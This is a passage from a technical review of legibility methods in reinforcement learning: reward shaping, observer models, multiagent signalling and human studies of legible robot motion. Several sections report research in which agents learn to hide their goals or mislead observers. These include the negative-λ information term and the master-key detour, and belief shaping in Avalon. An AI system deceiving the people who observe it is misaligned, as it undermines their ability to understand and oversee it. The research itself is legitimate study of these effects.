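In an undiscounted episode of T moves, the intermediate distances cancel and the total is λ(D₀ − D_T). The total therefore depends on the final belief alone, and the agent gets no extra reward for being clear early. In the two-route example with β = 1, the observer is almost certain of A by the end of either route, and the final Euclidean distances differ by only about 0.0007. The side door would make up for its extra step only if λ were above about 1,400. If the agent instead received a penalty of λD after every move, a λ of about 2.2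 would be enough. The same algebra applies to the entropy reward, with H in place of D.

#### Can the agent profit from a loop?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of improvement reward in a framework for teams, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D. They call a policy complete if it is certain to reach the goal within some finite time, and want to show that the extra reward can't lead the agent to go round in circles. Their condition is that whenever the agent returns to a state, the observer's belief also returns to what it was. In a review, *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, Li (2026) repeats the claim that the framework has a formal proof of completeness.

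The proof adds up the rewards around a loop, replaces every power of γ with 1, and concludes that the total can't exceed the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, which is zero. But replacing γ with 1 is sure to raise a sum only if none of its terms is negative. A loop that improves the belief and returns it to where it started must also contain a move that makes it worse. Take a loop of two moves with distances 1, 0 and 1:

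(1 − 0) + γ(0 − 1) = 1 − γ

This is positive whenever γ is below 1, because the agent collects the improvement at once and pays for the loss a step later.

The same thing can happen with a plausible observer. Under the path-cost formula for motion, the belief depends only on the agent's position, so the condition holds exactly. If the agent in the two-route example steps to L and back to S, the belief in A goes from 0.50 to 0.73 and back to 0.50. If D is one minus the belief and γ = 0.9, the loop earns 0.023λ.

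A loop that yields a net gain is worth repeating only if heading for the goal would earn less, as it sometimes does. Forever repeating the loop with distances 1, 0 and 1 earns λ/(1 + γ), or 0.53λ at γ = 0.9. A route to the goal that leaves the observer's distance at 1 for seven moves and brings it to 0 on the eighth earns γ⁷λ, or 0.48λ. The agent would then keep looping unless the task reward made up the difference. In the 2024 maze it easily did, because each move carried a penalty of 0.1 and the best-performing λ was only 0.01. The counterexample therefore shows that the proof fails, but it doesn't show that those agents looped.

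#### Why the missing discount matters

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential Φ for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential is −λD, with the observer's belief counted as part of the state, the added reward is

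λ(Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁)

The only difference from the improvement reward is the γ in front of the later distance. With this γ, the total over any endless run is λD₀ whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by looping or by being legible. The improvement reward makes an agent legible only because it leaves out the γ.

Without discounting, the two formulas are identical, and the agent can influence only the final belief. Potential-based shaping removes that influence too by setting the potential to zero when the episode ends. The extra reward may still help the agent learn faster, which is the purpose of this kind of shaping. A designer who wants early clarity should penalise the distance itself after every move, and can add a potential-based term if learning is slow.

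### Putting an observer in the training loop

The designer can avoid choosing a distance or a λ by training the agent with people. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot reached for one of several buttons while a person tried to predict which one it would press. The person pressed a button of the same colour as the predicted one as soon as they felt confident enough. The robot's reward depended on how quickly and successfully the two finished. The robot used model-free reinforcement learning to adjust its movements according to the results, without a model of how people infer its goal.

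In experiments with 30 people, the robot's movements became more legible even though its reward did not explicitly include legibility. Movements it had learned with one person were also more legible to others, which makes it less likely that the robot and each person had merely developed a private signal. How the designers represented the robot's policy also affected how widely legible the learned behaviour was.

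A reward for joint efficiency automatically accounts for the time that legibility takes. Suppose a direct reach lets the robot press its button after 2.0 seconds and the person after 3.0. With a wider reach, the robot takes 2.3 seconds, but the person recognises the target sooner and finishes after 2.2. The pair therefore finishes 0.7 seconds earlier. Exaggerating the reach any further would only delay them. An OAMDP can't capture this trade-off because its observer never acts. However, every training trial takes a person's time, which rules out the tens of thousands of episodes that Persiani and Hellström used.

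Simulated observers require much less effort. In *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, Bied and Chetouani (2020) added feedback from a simulated observer to the learner's reward. They compared three observers that differed in how they judged whether the agent was heading for its target. Liu et al. (2023) list the bases for this feedback as distance to the goal, the cost of the path compared with an optimal one, and the legibility function from robot motion. Across five environments, the agents with an observer learned significantly more legible paths than an ordinary Q-learner. This shows that the learner responds to the feedback, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would understand the paths sooner, because the researchers calculated legibility instead of asking people.

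The observer can also be a trained network. According to Liu and colleagues (2024), Zhao and colleagues (2020) scored the legibility of a robot's actions with a recurrent neural network that predicts motion. Their learner was an actor-critic, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Persiani and Hellström point out that this method and Bied and Chetouani's apply only to agents with a goal location, and that the designer has to retrain the agent when the goals or the environment change.

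#### Using inverse reinforcement learning

A more demanding observer would be an IRL program that watches each episode, infers a reward function from scratch and rewards the learner if the inference is right. Running IRL after every episode would take a lot of computation, and researchers have mostly used it for other purposes, such as testing finished policies.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use IRL to learn the legibility function itself. They argue that experts who assign legibility values by hand are subjective and inconsistent, and that assigning them this way is infeasible in complex problems. As Li describes it, the method starts with one set of efficient example paths and another of legible ones. IRL infers a reward function from the first set and a legibility function from the second. The method then combines the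 two functions with different weights, collects the combinations in a matrix, and factors it into two smaller matrices with no negative entries. One contains the refined reward and legibility functions, and the other contains the weights to put on each.

With this, the designer would not have to choose λ or an observer model. But someone still has to supply the legible examples, and the learner can only learn legibility as those examples show it. If the examples came from a planner with a Boltzmann observer, the learned function would tend to reproduce that observer's errors.

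### Making the policies for different goals differ

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do without a model of the observer. They train the policies for all the goals together, picking a goal at random for each episode, and maximise

expected task return + λ I(A; G | S)

I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. It measures how much someone who knows the policies could learn about the goal from an action. A negative λ makes the agent hide its goal. To estimate the information, the method averages over states the divergence

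KL( π(· | s, g) ‖ π₀(· | s) ), where π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) π(a | s, g)

Here ρ(g) is the probability of goal g at the start of an episode, and π₀ is the agent's average behavior in that state across the goals. The divergence is large when the agent's actions for its current goal would be unusual for the other goals.

Strouse and colleagues modify REINFORCE, a learning algorithm that runs an episode and makes an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected. They add λ times the divergence to the reward at each step, which leads the agent towards states where it can signal. They also adjust the policy directly to increase the divergence in the current state. Unlike Persiani and Hellström's penalty, the method therefore takes later signals into account.

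If the observer can't see actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the method can use the mutual information between state and goal. The agent then earns a bonus for being in states it visits more often under the current goal than on average across goals. Estimating this requires counting visits to each state, which is impractical if there are very many states.

Mutual information, unlike the entropy reward in the maze, assumes an observer who knows the trained policies and so interprets the actions correctly on average. Less uncertainty then means more correct guesses. In the maze, the observer expected the ordinary policy while the agent followed another one, so the observer could become more certain and still be wrong.

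The divergence overestimates what the observer still has to learn because Strouse and colleagues use the starting probabilities ρ(g) in every state. Exact mutual information would use the probability of each goal given the agent's current state, which may already be close to 1 for one goal. With ρ(g), the agent can keep earning a reward for signals the observer no longer needs, as it can with the fixed PoLMDP reward.

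#### How much it helped a second agent

In the first experiment, the two goals were in the top corners of a five-by-five grid. With λ = 0.025, the agent signalled its goal with every move, going left for the left goal and right for the right one. With λ = −0.025, it went up as far as it could before turning.

Strouse and colleagues then froze the agent's policy and trained a second agent, the observer, which had to infer the goal by watching the first. They trained five first agents of each kind and ten observers for each of those, and reported the best observer. Observers took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it than when the first agent shared it. With a first agent trained without the information term, the result was in between and closer to sharing, so much of the difference came from hiding, and signalling improved less on ordinary behaviour.

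The agent lost no reward by signalling in this grid, since it was choosing among equally short routes. In a second game, it could open the right door with a key that fitted only that door, or hide its goal by taking a longer route to a master key that fitted both. With λ = −0.25, it learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. With λ = 0.25, it took the shortest route, as it did with no information term. In these experiments, the agent therefore sometimes gave up reward to hide its goal, but did not do so to reveal it.

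The observers in both games also had about 200,000 steps of practice with the agent they were watching, so they could learn whatever code it used. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that an observer with limited abilities might not decode all the information, and treat the mutual information as an upper limit on what the observer can infer. The problem is worse for an observer who is new to the agent. Suppose an agent can reach either A or B through a north door or a south door, all at the same cost. A policy that uses the north door for A and the south door for B conveys the goal perfectly to an observer who knows the code, and so does the reverse policy. An observer who expects only efficient behaviour would still give each goal a probability of 0.50, whichever door the agent used.

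## Legible agents in teams

The second agent in Strouse and colleagues' experiments had to reach the goal itself, so a clearer signal saved it steps. If two such agents share a reward, the designer may not need to reward legibility separately, because the partner's response to an informative detour can gain more reward than the detour loses, as with the robot's wider reach in the button-pressing example.

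Whether it does depends on what the partner does while unsure. Suppose a follower waits at J in the two-route example, three steps from each goal. It has to meet the leader at A, but only the leader knows that. The follower is a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 and equal priors. An eager follower heads for the more likely goal after each of the leader's moves, while a patient one stays at J until it assigns one goal a probability of at least 0.6.

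| Follower | Leader's route | Leader's moves | Follower's moves | Total moves | Turns until both are at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | Through J | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Eager | Through L | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Patient | Through J | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Patient | Through L | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The leader's move to J slightly favours B, so the eager follower sets off the wrong way and wastes two moves. The side door adds only one move for the leader, so a leader that minimises the total number of moves will use it, even with no legibility reward. With the patient follower, the side door adds a move and doesn't bring the pair together any sooner.

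Liu and colleagues open their 2024 paper on teams with a similar example on a larger grid. A leader and a follower have to meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows it is exit B. The first five steps of the leader's shortest route could equally well lead to exit C, so the follower trails behind and takes a long detour. The two make eighteen moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that rules out C early, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total drops to sixteen.

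The leader benefits from its partner's savings only if the two are on the same side. In Strouse and colleagues' game with keys and doors, the second agent was a rival with a shorter path to the doors. When the first agent took its shortest route, the rival beat or tied it in nearly every episode. That fell to well under half of episodes when the first agent had learned to hide its goal by fetching the master key.

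### When a shared reward isn't enough

Two learners that share a reward may fail to discover signalling. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, trained a "guide" and a "listener" in a space with three landmarks. The guide knew which landmark was the listener's goal but could communicate only by moving. Both agents received the same reward, which increased as the listener got closer to its goal. With this reward alone, the listener learned to ignore the guide and go to the middle of the three landmarks.

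A listener that has no information can reasonably stand in the middle. If the guide doesn't signal and the listener ignores the guide, neither gains much by being the first to change.

Tian and colleagues broke this deadlock by adding a reward for improving the listener's belief:

λ (D_best − D_now)

D is minus the log of the listener's belief in the true goal, and D_best is the lowest value D has reached so far. An ordinary improvement reward can let the guide gain reward by repeatedly lowering and restoring the listener's belief. Measuring change from D_best prevents this, because the guide is penalized when the belief falls and gets no reward for restoring it.

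With this addition, the guide learned to go to the goal landmark and the listener learned to follow. The guide had to estimate the listener's belief with its own model, trained on different data. The guide could also work with an ordinary reinforcement learner with no belief model, so the signal didn't depend on the agents having matching models.

### Multiagent Active Legibility

Liu and colleagues' framework, Multiagent Active Legibility (MAAL), applies the same idea to any number of agents. Each agent has its own goal and may have to work out everyone else's. At every step, an agent does the following:

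1. It updates its belief about each teammate's goal from that teammate's actions, using Bayes' rule or a neural network. All goals start out equally likely.
2. It estimates what its teammates believe about its own goal.
3. It chooses an action based on what it observes, its own goal and its beliefs about its teammates' goals.
4. It adds λ times the improvement in its teammates' estimated belief to the task reward, and learns from the total.

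The second step is the hardest. If the agents train together, an agent can query its teammates' beliefs. Otherwise, it has to infer them from whether its teammates' actions fit its plan. Once it has these estimates, each agent can use an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm.

Liu and colleagues order the arguments of the divergence in a way that makes it infinite while any doubt remains. A working version needs either the order that Tian and colleagues use or some other way to keep the values finite.

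With several teammates, the agent takes a weighted average of their beliefs about it, and the designer can give more weight to teammates whose understanding matters more. This average can hide a serious misunderstanding. If one teammate gives the true goal a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, the average with equal weights is 0.50, the same as if both were undecided. The divergence of that average, in the usable order, is 0.69. Averaging the teammates' individual divergences instead gives 1.97, so the agent would have a much stronger reason to correct the mistaken teammate.

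The agent's inputs also leave out what its teammates believe about it, so the agent may not know whether it still needs to signal. This matters less if the agent can see where its teammates are going, since a follower walking towards the right exit has probably understood.

### Testing the framework in a maze

The Lead-Follow Maze is a grid of 10 by 16 cells with walls and four exits. The leader knows the target exit, the follower doesn't, and they succeed only if both are there at the same time. The follower infers the exit with Bayes' rule and, after each episode, uses the true exit to improve its model of the leader.

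Liu and colleagues ran each algorithm five or six times. Their baselines included independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone, and value-decomposition networks (VDN), which treat the team's value as the sum of the members' values.

| Algorithm | Score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| MAAL with Q-learning | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.2 |
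| VDN | 0.49 ± 0.46 | 7.8 |
| MAAL with a deep Q-network | −0.11 ± 0.13 | 12.8 |
| MAAL with SARSA | −0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.8 |

The scores are useful for ranking the algorithms, but their scale is unclear. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per move, so a score of 0.89 would mean that the agents usually finished in about one move, which is hardly possible in a maze of this size.

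The best result used a λ of 0.01. At 0.1, the score fell considerably, probably because the leader put too much effort into signalling. Two measures of recognition kept improving as λ rose:

- The prediction correctness ratio is the share of episodes in which the follower predicts the leader's exit correctly. If it is right in 415 of 1,000 episodes, the ratio is 0.415.
- The prediction time ratio is the number of steps before the follower settles on the right exit, divided by the length of the episode. If it settles at step 15 of 50, the ratio is 0.3.

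Without the legibility reward, the follower was right in fewer than 70% of episodes and took almost half the journey to settle. With larger weights on that reward, its accuracy approached 100% and the time ratio, the fraction of the journey it took to settle, nearly halved. Choosing λ by these measures would therefore have made the team worse at its task. The time ratio can also improve because the leader takes a longer route. If the follower still settles at step 15 but the journey grows from 50 steps to 75, the ratio falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

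The versions that used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and a deep Q-network both scored below zero, and below independent Q-learning with no legibility reward. A small λ raised their success rates, from 15% to 20% for SARSA and by ten percentage points for the deep Q-network. Clearer signals evidently can't make up for an algorithm that performs poorly in the maze itself. The gain for SARSA may be noise, since there were so few runs.

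#### A chain of observers

In Simple Navigation, the second task, three agents move through a continuous space with six landmarks and several obstacles. Only agent 1 knows the target landmark. Agent 2 can watch only agent 1, and agent 3 can watch only agent 2, so agent 2 has to infer the target from agent 1 and signal it to agent 3. Each observer uses a recurrent network to guess the goal of the agent it is watching.

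MAAL performed best with deep deterministic policy gradient, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, scoring −1.39 ± 0.06. The best baseline, VDN, scored −1.88 ± 0.15, and MAAL with a deep Q-network only matched VDN.

Mistakes can accumulate along such a chain. If agents 2 and 3 each read the target of the agent ahead correctly 80% of the time, both readings are correct only 64% of the time. Making agent 2 more legible doesn't help if it has misread agent 1, because agent 3 will then be more certain of the wrong landmark.

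#### What the results support

In both tasks, the gap between the best MAAL version and the best baseline is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But legibility may not explain all of it, because MAAL's followers also have a module for recognising goals, which the baselines lack. The summary of scores doesn't include MAAL with Q-learning and λ = 0, which would separate the two effects. The follower's accuracy rises with λ, which is better evidence for the effect of legibility because the module was the same throughout.

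Liu and colleagues designed both tasks so that one agent has information the others need and can convey it only by moving. The results suggest that legibility can help when recognising the goal is the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how MAAL would perform in other environments and propose testing it on the video game *StarCraft*.

### One legible leader and an ordinary follower

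*Teammates, Am I Clear?* tests legibility in two established tasks. It uses the fixed PoLMDP reward because MAAL's underlying model assumes that every agent is legible, but in these tasks only the leader is. All the agents first learn to do the task well together. The follower's policy then stays fixed while the leader trains with the follower to maximise the legibility reward.

Each team had one leader, which knew the order of the objectives, and one follower, which inferred the next objective with Bayes' rule. The follower always used an ordinary optimal policy. The experiment compared a legible leader with an optimal one over the same starting positions and sequences of objectives.

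In the foraging task, two agents had to collect six food items. Neither could pick up an item alone, so the follower had to know where to go. The team with the legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes, including the three largest. On the other two, the difference was about one step (38 against 39 on the 5×5 grid and 54 against 55 on the 8×8 grid). Each team completed about 250 runs on each grid size.

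Followers identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8×8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones. A larger grid gives the leader more ways to separate one item from the others, and a wrong guess by the follower wastes more time. Faster recognition doesn't always save the team time. On the 8×8 grid, followers identified the item significantly sooner (p < 0.001), but the team finished no sooner.

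In the second task, two hunters chased seven prey that moved to stay as far from the hunters as possible. The table gives approximate averages over 200 runs per team.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Steps to catch all prey, optimal leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 90 | 113 | Yes |
| 15×15 | 135 | 135 | Yes |
| 20×20 | 315 | 315 | No |

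The pattern is the reverse of the one in foraging, where the benefit was clearest on larger grids. According to the paper, an optimal leader goes straight for its target, which leaves the prey less time to cluster. A legible leader may lose that time by signalling. In foraging, a detour only adds steps because food items don't move, but prey can use the delay to get into a better position.

These prey responded only to the hunters' positions and didn't interpret the leader's signals. An opponent that could infer the target from the leader's movements might increase the disadvantages of legibility, as the rival did in Strouse and colleagues' game.

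The two studies also treat the team's reward differently. A MAAL agent earns the task reward plus a legibility bonus, so a detour that slows the team down lowers its task reward. The legible leader in the foraging and hunting tasks maximises only the legibility reward, so any benefit to the team is a by-product.

### When several agents signal

Teams without a single leader need signals in more than one direction. Tian and colleagues studied this in bridge, where two partners take turns bidding and each sees only their own cards. Each bid gives the partner information about the bidder's hand and affects the partner's next bid. In one example, West bid clubs, East raised its estimate of West's clubs and bid hearts, and West then raised its estimate of East's hearts. Partners trained with the belief reward learned more slowly at first but eventually bid better than partners trained without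 it. However, they developed their own bidding convention, and Tian and colleagues left open how well agents with different belief models could work together.

A robot working with people may need to show what it has understood as well as what it intends. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot infers which goal a person is steering it towards and moves in a way that shows its guess. A person who sees that the guess is wrong has a chance to correct the robot before it goes any further. In a simulation study with 100 trials per condition, people correctly identified the robot's guess in 54% of trials with standard assistance, 96% with medium legibility and 99% with high legibility. Their average rating of the collaboration rose from 4.25 with standard assistance to 7.00 with medium legibility, and high legibility brought no further gain (6.95).

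The adaptive controllers in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study also infer which side a walker prefers, then signal a matching side. Goyal and colleagues measured how long before the closest approach the robot and walker settled on a course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. This was 1.63 and 1.16 seconds for the adaptive controllers, 0.28 seconds for the robot with no legibility term, and 0.08 seconds for the one that signalled its destination.

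Part of this gain may have come from the robot moving aside rather than from the walker understanding it. The adaptive robots did 19% to 23% of the work of avoiding a collision, compared with 9% for the destination-signalling robot. A controller that signalled a side chosen at random still achieved 1.22 seconds, which suggests that signalling early helps even when the robot doesn't adapt to the walker.

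#### Different observers, different beliefs

An agent with several observers may want to inform some and mislead others. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies this in games where players have secret roles. The agent separately tracks each observer's belief about its role. It learns a value function V(o, B) that predicts task reward from what the agent sees, o, and all the observers' beliefs, B. The agent then adjusts its policy to bring about beliefs with high predicted value k steps ahead. There is no fixed reward for being clear or deceptive, so the agent reveals its role only where doing so should help it win.

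In a version of the social deduction game Avalon, the agent won 56% of games when it modelled each observer separately and looked one step ahead. It won at most 42% when it used one model for all of them. An ordinary reinforcement learner won 34%, and one with a fixed reward for hiding its role won 24%. A poorly chosen reward for changing beliefs therefore led to worse results than no such reward, as the larger λ did in the Lead-Follow Maze.

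Looking further ahead makes errors in the agent's model of the observer more damaging. Sane and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates of its actions' log-probabilities from the observer's viewpoint are wrong by at most ε at each step, its prediction of the observer's belief is off by at most 2kε after k steps. This error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual beliefs, which can't exceed 2. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 after one step and 1 after five. In a visually complex rescue game, the agent won about 21% of games when looking three steps ahead but only 7% when looking five steps ahead, although the first figure varied widely between runs. The agents in these experiments had trained alongside their observers, and Sane and colleagues haven't tested whether the learned behaviour works with unfamiliar observers.

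## Testing the policy on inverse reinforcement learners and on people

MacNally and colleagues' transparent planner lost its advantage with an observer that counted landmarks, so a fair test of a legible policy needs an observer the planner didn't model. It also needs an ordinary policy for comparison.

### Setting up the comparison

The usual baseline is a task-optimal policy, but a task can have many optimal policies, and some are more legible than others. If the solver happens to return one that takes the agent through a rival goal, the legible policy shows an improvement that could have come from choosing a different optimal policy. A fairer baseline breaks ties at random and is averaged over many runs.

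The observer can be an IRL program or a person. People learn from what they see, so it is safest to show each person only one of the policies. The test should then measure:

- accuracy, the share of runs in which the observer names the true goal after a given number of steps
- time to a correct and stable guess, the number of steps after which the observer names the true goal and doesn't change the answer
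- confidence, together with whether the answer was right
- task cost, the time or reward the agent gave up.

The stability of guesses matters because an early correct guess may be luck. Someone who picks one of six goals at random after every move has a 52% chance of naming the true one at least once in the first four moves. Confidence means little without accuracy, since a misleading policy can make people very sure of the wrong goal. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) combines the two in a signed score, in which a confidence rating from 1 to 7 is positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong.

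The two-route example shows why task cost belongs on the list. With β = 1, an observer who names a goal once their belief in it reaches 0.9 will name A after two moves if the agent goes through L, and after three if it goes through J. But the agent arrives one move later through L, and a test that recorded only the observer's answers would not measure that delay.

### An IRL program as the observer

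Faria and colleagues tested their PoLMDP policies with gradient IRL, which searches for the reward function r that makes the observed examples most probable:

maximise Π P(sₙ, aₙ | r), where P(s, a | r) ∝ exp(η Q(s, a; r))

Here η has the same role as β. The program received examples from four 10×10 mazes, each with six possible goals, and estimated the most likely goal after each new example. One copy learned from PoLMDP examples and another from task-optimal ones.

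For the test with unconnected examples, Faria and colleagues drew 250 sets of 20 random states in each maze and recorded the action the policy would take in each state. The program was correct about 80% of the time after five PoLMDP examples or seven optimal ones. After about 12 examples, it was equally accurate with either kind.

To test whole trajectories, Faria and colleagues sampled 250 starting positions in each maze. The agent made ten runs of 20 steps from each position to every goal, and the program saw each run one step at a time. The PoLMDP examples seemed slightly better early on, but the difference wasn't significant. They still conclude that the program learned faster from PoLMDP in both tests, which is more than the trajectory results support.

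The two-route example suggests why the tests came out differently. Suppose a Boltzmann observer with β = 1 sees an agent bound for A leave S five times, but never sees what it does next. The observer's belief in A reaches 0.98 if the agent goes to L every time, but falls to 0.28 if it goes to J every time, because each move to J is slight evidence for B. When the observer follows a single journey, the belief after two moves is 0.93 through L and 0.86 through J. Even on the direct route through J, the agent has to turn towards A on its second move, which makes up for the ambiguous first move.

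People who watch a robot cross a warehouse see a connected route, so the result for whole trajectories is more relevant to them. The result for unconnected examples applies better to someone who looks up occasionally, or to a teacher who picks separate examples. A legible policy could still help a continuous observer in the first few steps, but a test would have to focus on those steps to detect the benefit.

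The IRL program is also a fairly easy test because, like the planner, it applies an exponential formula to the Q-values for each goal and has a perfect model of the maze. The main difference is that it combines evidence from all the examples so far.

### Why a goal is easier to infer than a reward function

The program in these mazes had to choose among six goals, so guessing would have been right one time in six. Recovering an unknown reward function is much harder, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the optimal policies. Adding the potential-based term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that Ng, Harada and Russell identified doesn't change them either, because it lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s).

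A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, so its mistakes can give an observer more information about its reward function. But an agent with doubled rewards and half the β makes the same mistakes equally often, and the potential cancels because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The observer therefore can't tell which of these reward functions the agent has, however long it watches the agent in that environment.

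Giving the observer a short list of possible goals removes most of this ambiguity. In a maze with six possible goals, the six reward functions can share the same scale and differ only in where the goal is. An observer who picks the right one has worked out where the agent is going, but may not know what risks or costs it would accept to get there.

The observer may also never have seen a situation that reveals those trade-offs. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a self-driving car on an empty highway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is aggressive or cautious, so its passengers find out which it is only when another car gets in the way.

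### Choosing the situations people see

Huang and colleagues address this by choosing the situations instead of the actions. Their simulated car always drives optimally for its own reward function, a weighted sum of five features, including distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. They want people to be able to predict how the car would drive in new traffic.

The method searches 21,216 highway situations for those that most increase a model observer's belief in the true weights. A model observer that uses exact IRL rules out any weights for which the observed driving isn't optimal. A single example was enough for this observer, because any other weights would have produced at least slightly different driving in that situation.

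People can't detect such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled observers who make looser comparisons. Some of these observers rule out a set of weights only if its best trajectory differs from the observed one by more than a threshold. Others lower its probability gradually:

P(trajectory | weights) ∝ exp(−β d)

Here d is the distance between the observed trajectory and the best one for those weights. Huang and colleagues tried three distances: the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the paths, and whether the car used the same strategy, such as merging in front. When d is the difference in reward, the formula describes a Boltzmann observer that judges whole trajectories.

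They then tested every set of examples on every simulated observer. Each set worked best for the observer it was designed for, but the sets based on physical distance also worked well for the others. The exact observer learned the weights from every set, including a random one, so testing with that observer alone would have made all the methods look equally good.

In the human study, 161 people who passed an attention check saw how the car drove in the chosen situations. They then tried to pick its trajectory from four options in each of six new situations. People did best with examples based on physical distance and worst with examples based on reward, although the overall effect of the distance measure was marginal (p = 0.07). Most legible planners compare rewards or costs, so this is weak evidence that they may be modelling the wrong kind of similarity.

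People also made a mistake that none of the observer models had predicted. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on cases of merging behind than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues therefore added a rule, which they call coverage, that makes the method show every driving strategy the car uses. The table gives the main comparisons of people's signed confidence scores.

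| Examples chosen with | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate observer | Exact observer | 0.025 |
| Best approximate observer | Random situations | 0.23 |
| Coverage alone | Random situations | 0.159 |
| Best approximate observer and coverage | Random situations | 0.049 |

The two significant results are weaker than they look because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five approximate observers after seeing how people did with each, and added coverage in response to the same data. A new study with the method fixed in advance would be more convincing. The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with their performance (r = 0.03).

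*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave people a similar task in its user study. Participants knew which features mattered in each of three domains, but had to infer the weights from demonstrations and then predict the robot's behaviour in new environments. Outside a study, people would usually have to guess the features as well, so more reward functions could explain what they see.

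### People watching a legible policy

The PoLMDP study is the largest human test of a legible MDP policy. Faria and colleagues recruited 150 people online and divided them between the legible policy and the optimal one. Each person watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured areas. They stopped each video when they thought they knew which area the robot was heading for, then named the area and rated their confidence.

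| Measure | PoLMDP policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 70% |
| Average time | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The accuracy test seems to have treated all 1,500 or so answers as independent, although each person gave ten and some people are better at the game than others. This overstates the certainty of the result, but the difference would still be significant if the test statistic (χ² = 48.9) were a third of that size.

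The result for time is harder to interpret. When someone gave a wrong answer, Faria and colleagues recorded the full length of the video as their time, so having more wrong answers raised a group's average. If people in both groups took 13.12 seconds when they were right, and the videos they got wrong lasted 30.12 seconds, the averages would be 15.67 and 18.22 seconds, as reported, even though neither group recognised the goal faster. There may well be a real difference in speed, but showing it would require the times for correct answers alone, or the share of people who had answered correctly by each second.

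The confidence ratings differ by only 0.3 points, although people who watched the optimal policy were wrong twice as often as those who watched the legible one. If people were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, Huang and colleagues' signed score would be about 4.3 for the legible policy and 2.3 for the optimal one. So the legible policy may have helped mainly by reducing the number of people who were confidently wrong.

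Each person gave only one answer per video, so the study couldn't measure whether guesses were stable. Its three measures also don't include how much longer the legible routes took.

According to Faria and colleagues, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* compared the legible MDP's policies with standard optimal ones in a user study and found initial evidence that people interpret the legible MDP's behaviour better.

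#### Clutter and viewpoint

Results from one scene may not carry over to another. In *Through the Clutter*, people who watched Baxter robots in person found a new motion planner significantly more legible than the leading existing one in a cluttered tool-sorting task. However, the new planner's performance differed significantly between cluttered and uncluttered scenes. A designer who tests only on an empty table could therefore choose the wrong planner for a cluttered one.

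The observer's viewpoint can matter just as much, and a test with one well-placed camera would miss the problems that two studies found. Faria and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a robot served water to groups of three people. Legible movements helped the groups work with the robot, but from some positions a movement seemed aimed at the wrong person. Faria and colleagues therefore defined a movement's legibility as its average over everyone in the group. In the restaurant study in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, people did worse with paths that the robot had planned for someone else. What was in their field of view affected their guesses more than where they sat relative to the intended observer.

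### People who have to respond

Goyal and colleagues criticise studies in which people only watch, because pedestrians also move and adapt to the robot. In their own study, participants walked past the robot while putting stickers on a pad at each end of the hallway, so the researchers could measure how people walked as well as what they thought of the robot. The two measures didn't always match, as the results for distracted walkers showed.

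An effect found in simulation can also be smaller in a test with real users. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, legible motion reduced users' effort by 47% in simulation and by 27% with a physical robot, which was still a significant reduction. People recognised sooner that the robot had understood them, so they could stop steering and let it finish.

Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr tested legible action choice in LEGO assembly, where a person and a robot built in rounds. They modelled the task as an MDP with a hidden goal. The robot chose actions with a short-sighted rule because solving the full model would have taken too much computation. The method improved collaboration and helped people when the task's goal was unclear.

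#### When people don't trust the robot

Sometimes an observer cares less about an agent's goal than about what the agent might do on the way. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, consider a cleaning robot whose owner worries that it will steal from a safe. They imagine a second agent that earns reward only for forbidden actions, and compute its Q-values. In each state, the robot prefers the action that has the lowest Q-value for this second agent, as long as the robot's expected task return stays above a set minimum. This approach, which they call legible avoidance, doesn't require the observer to have a list of candidate goals that includes the true one.

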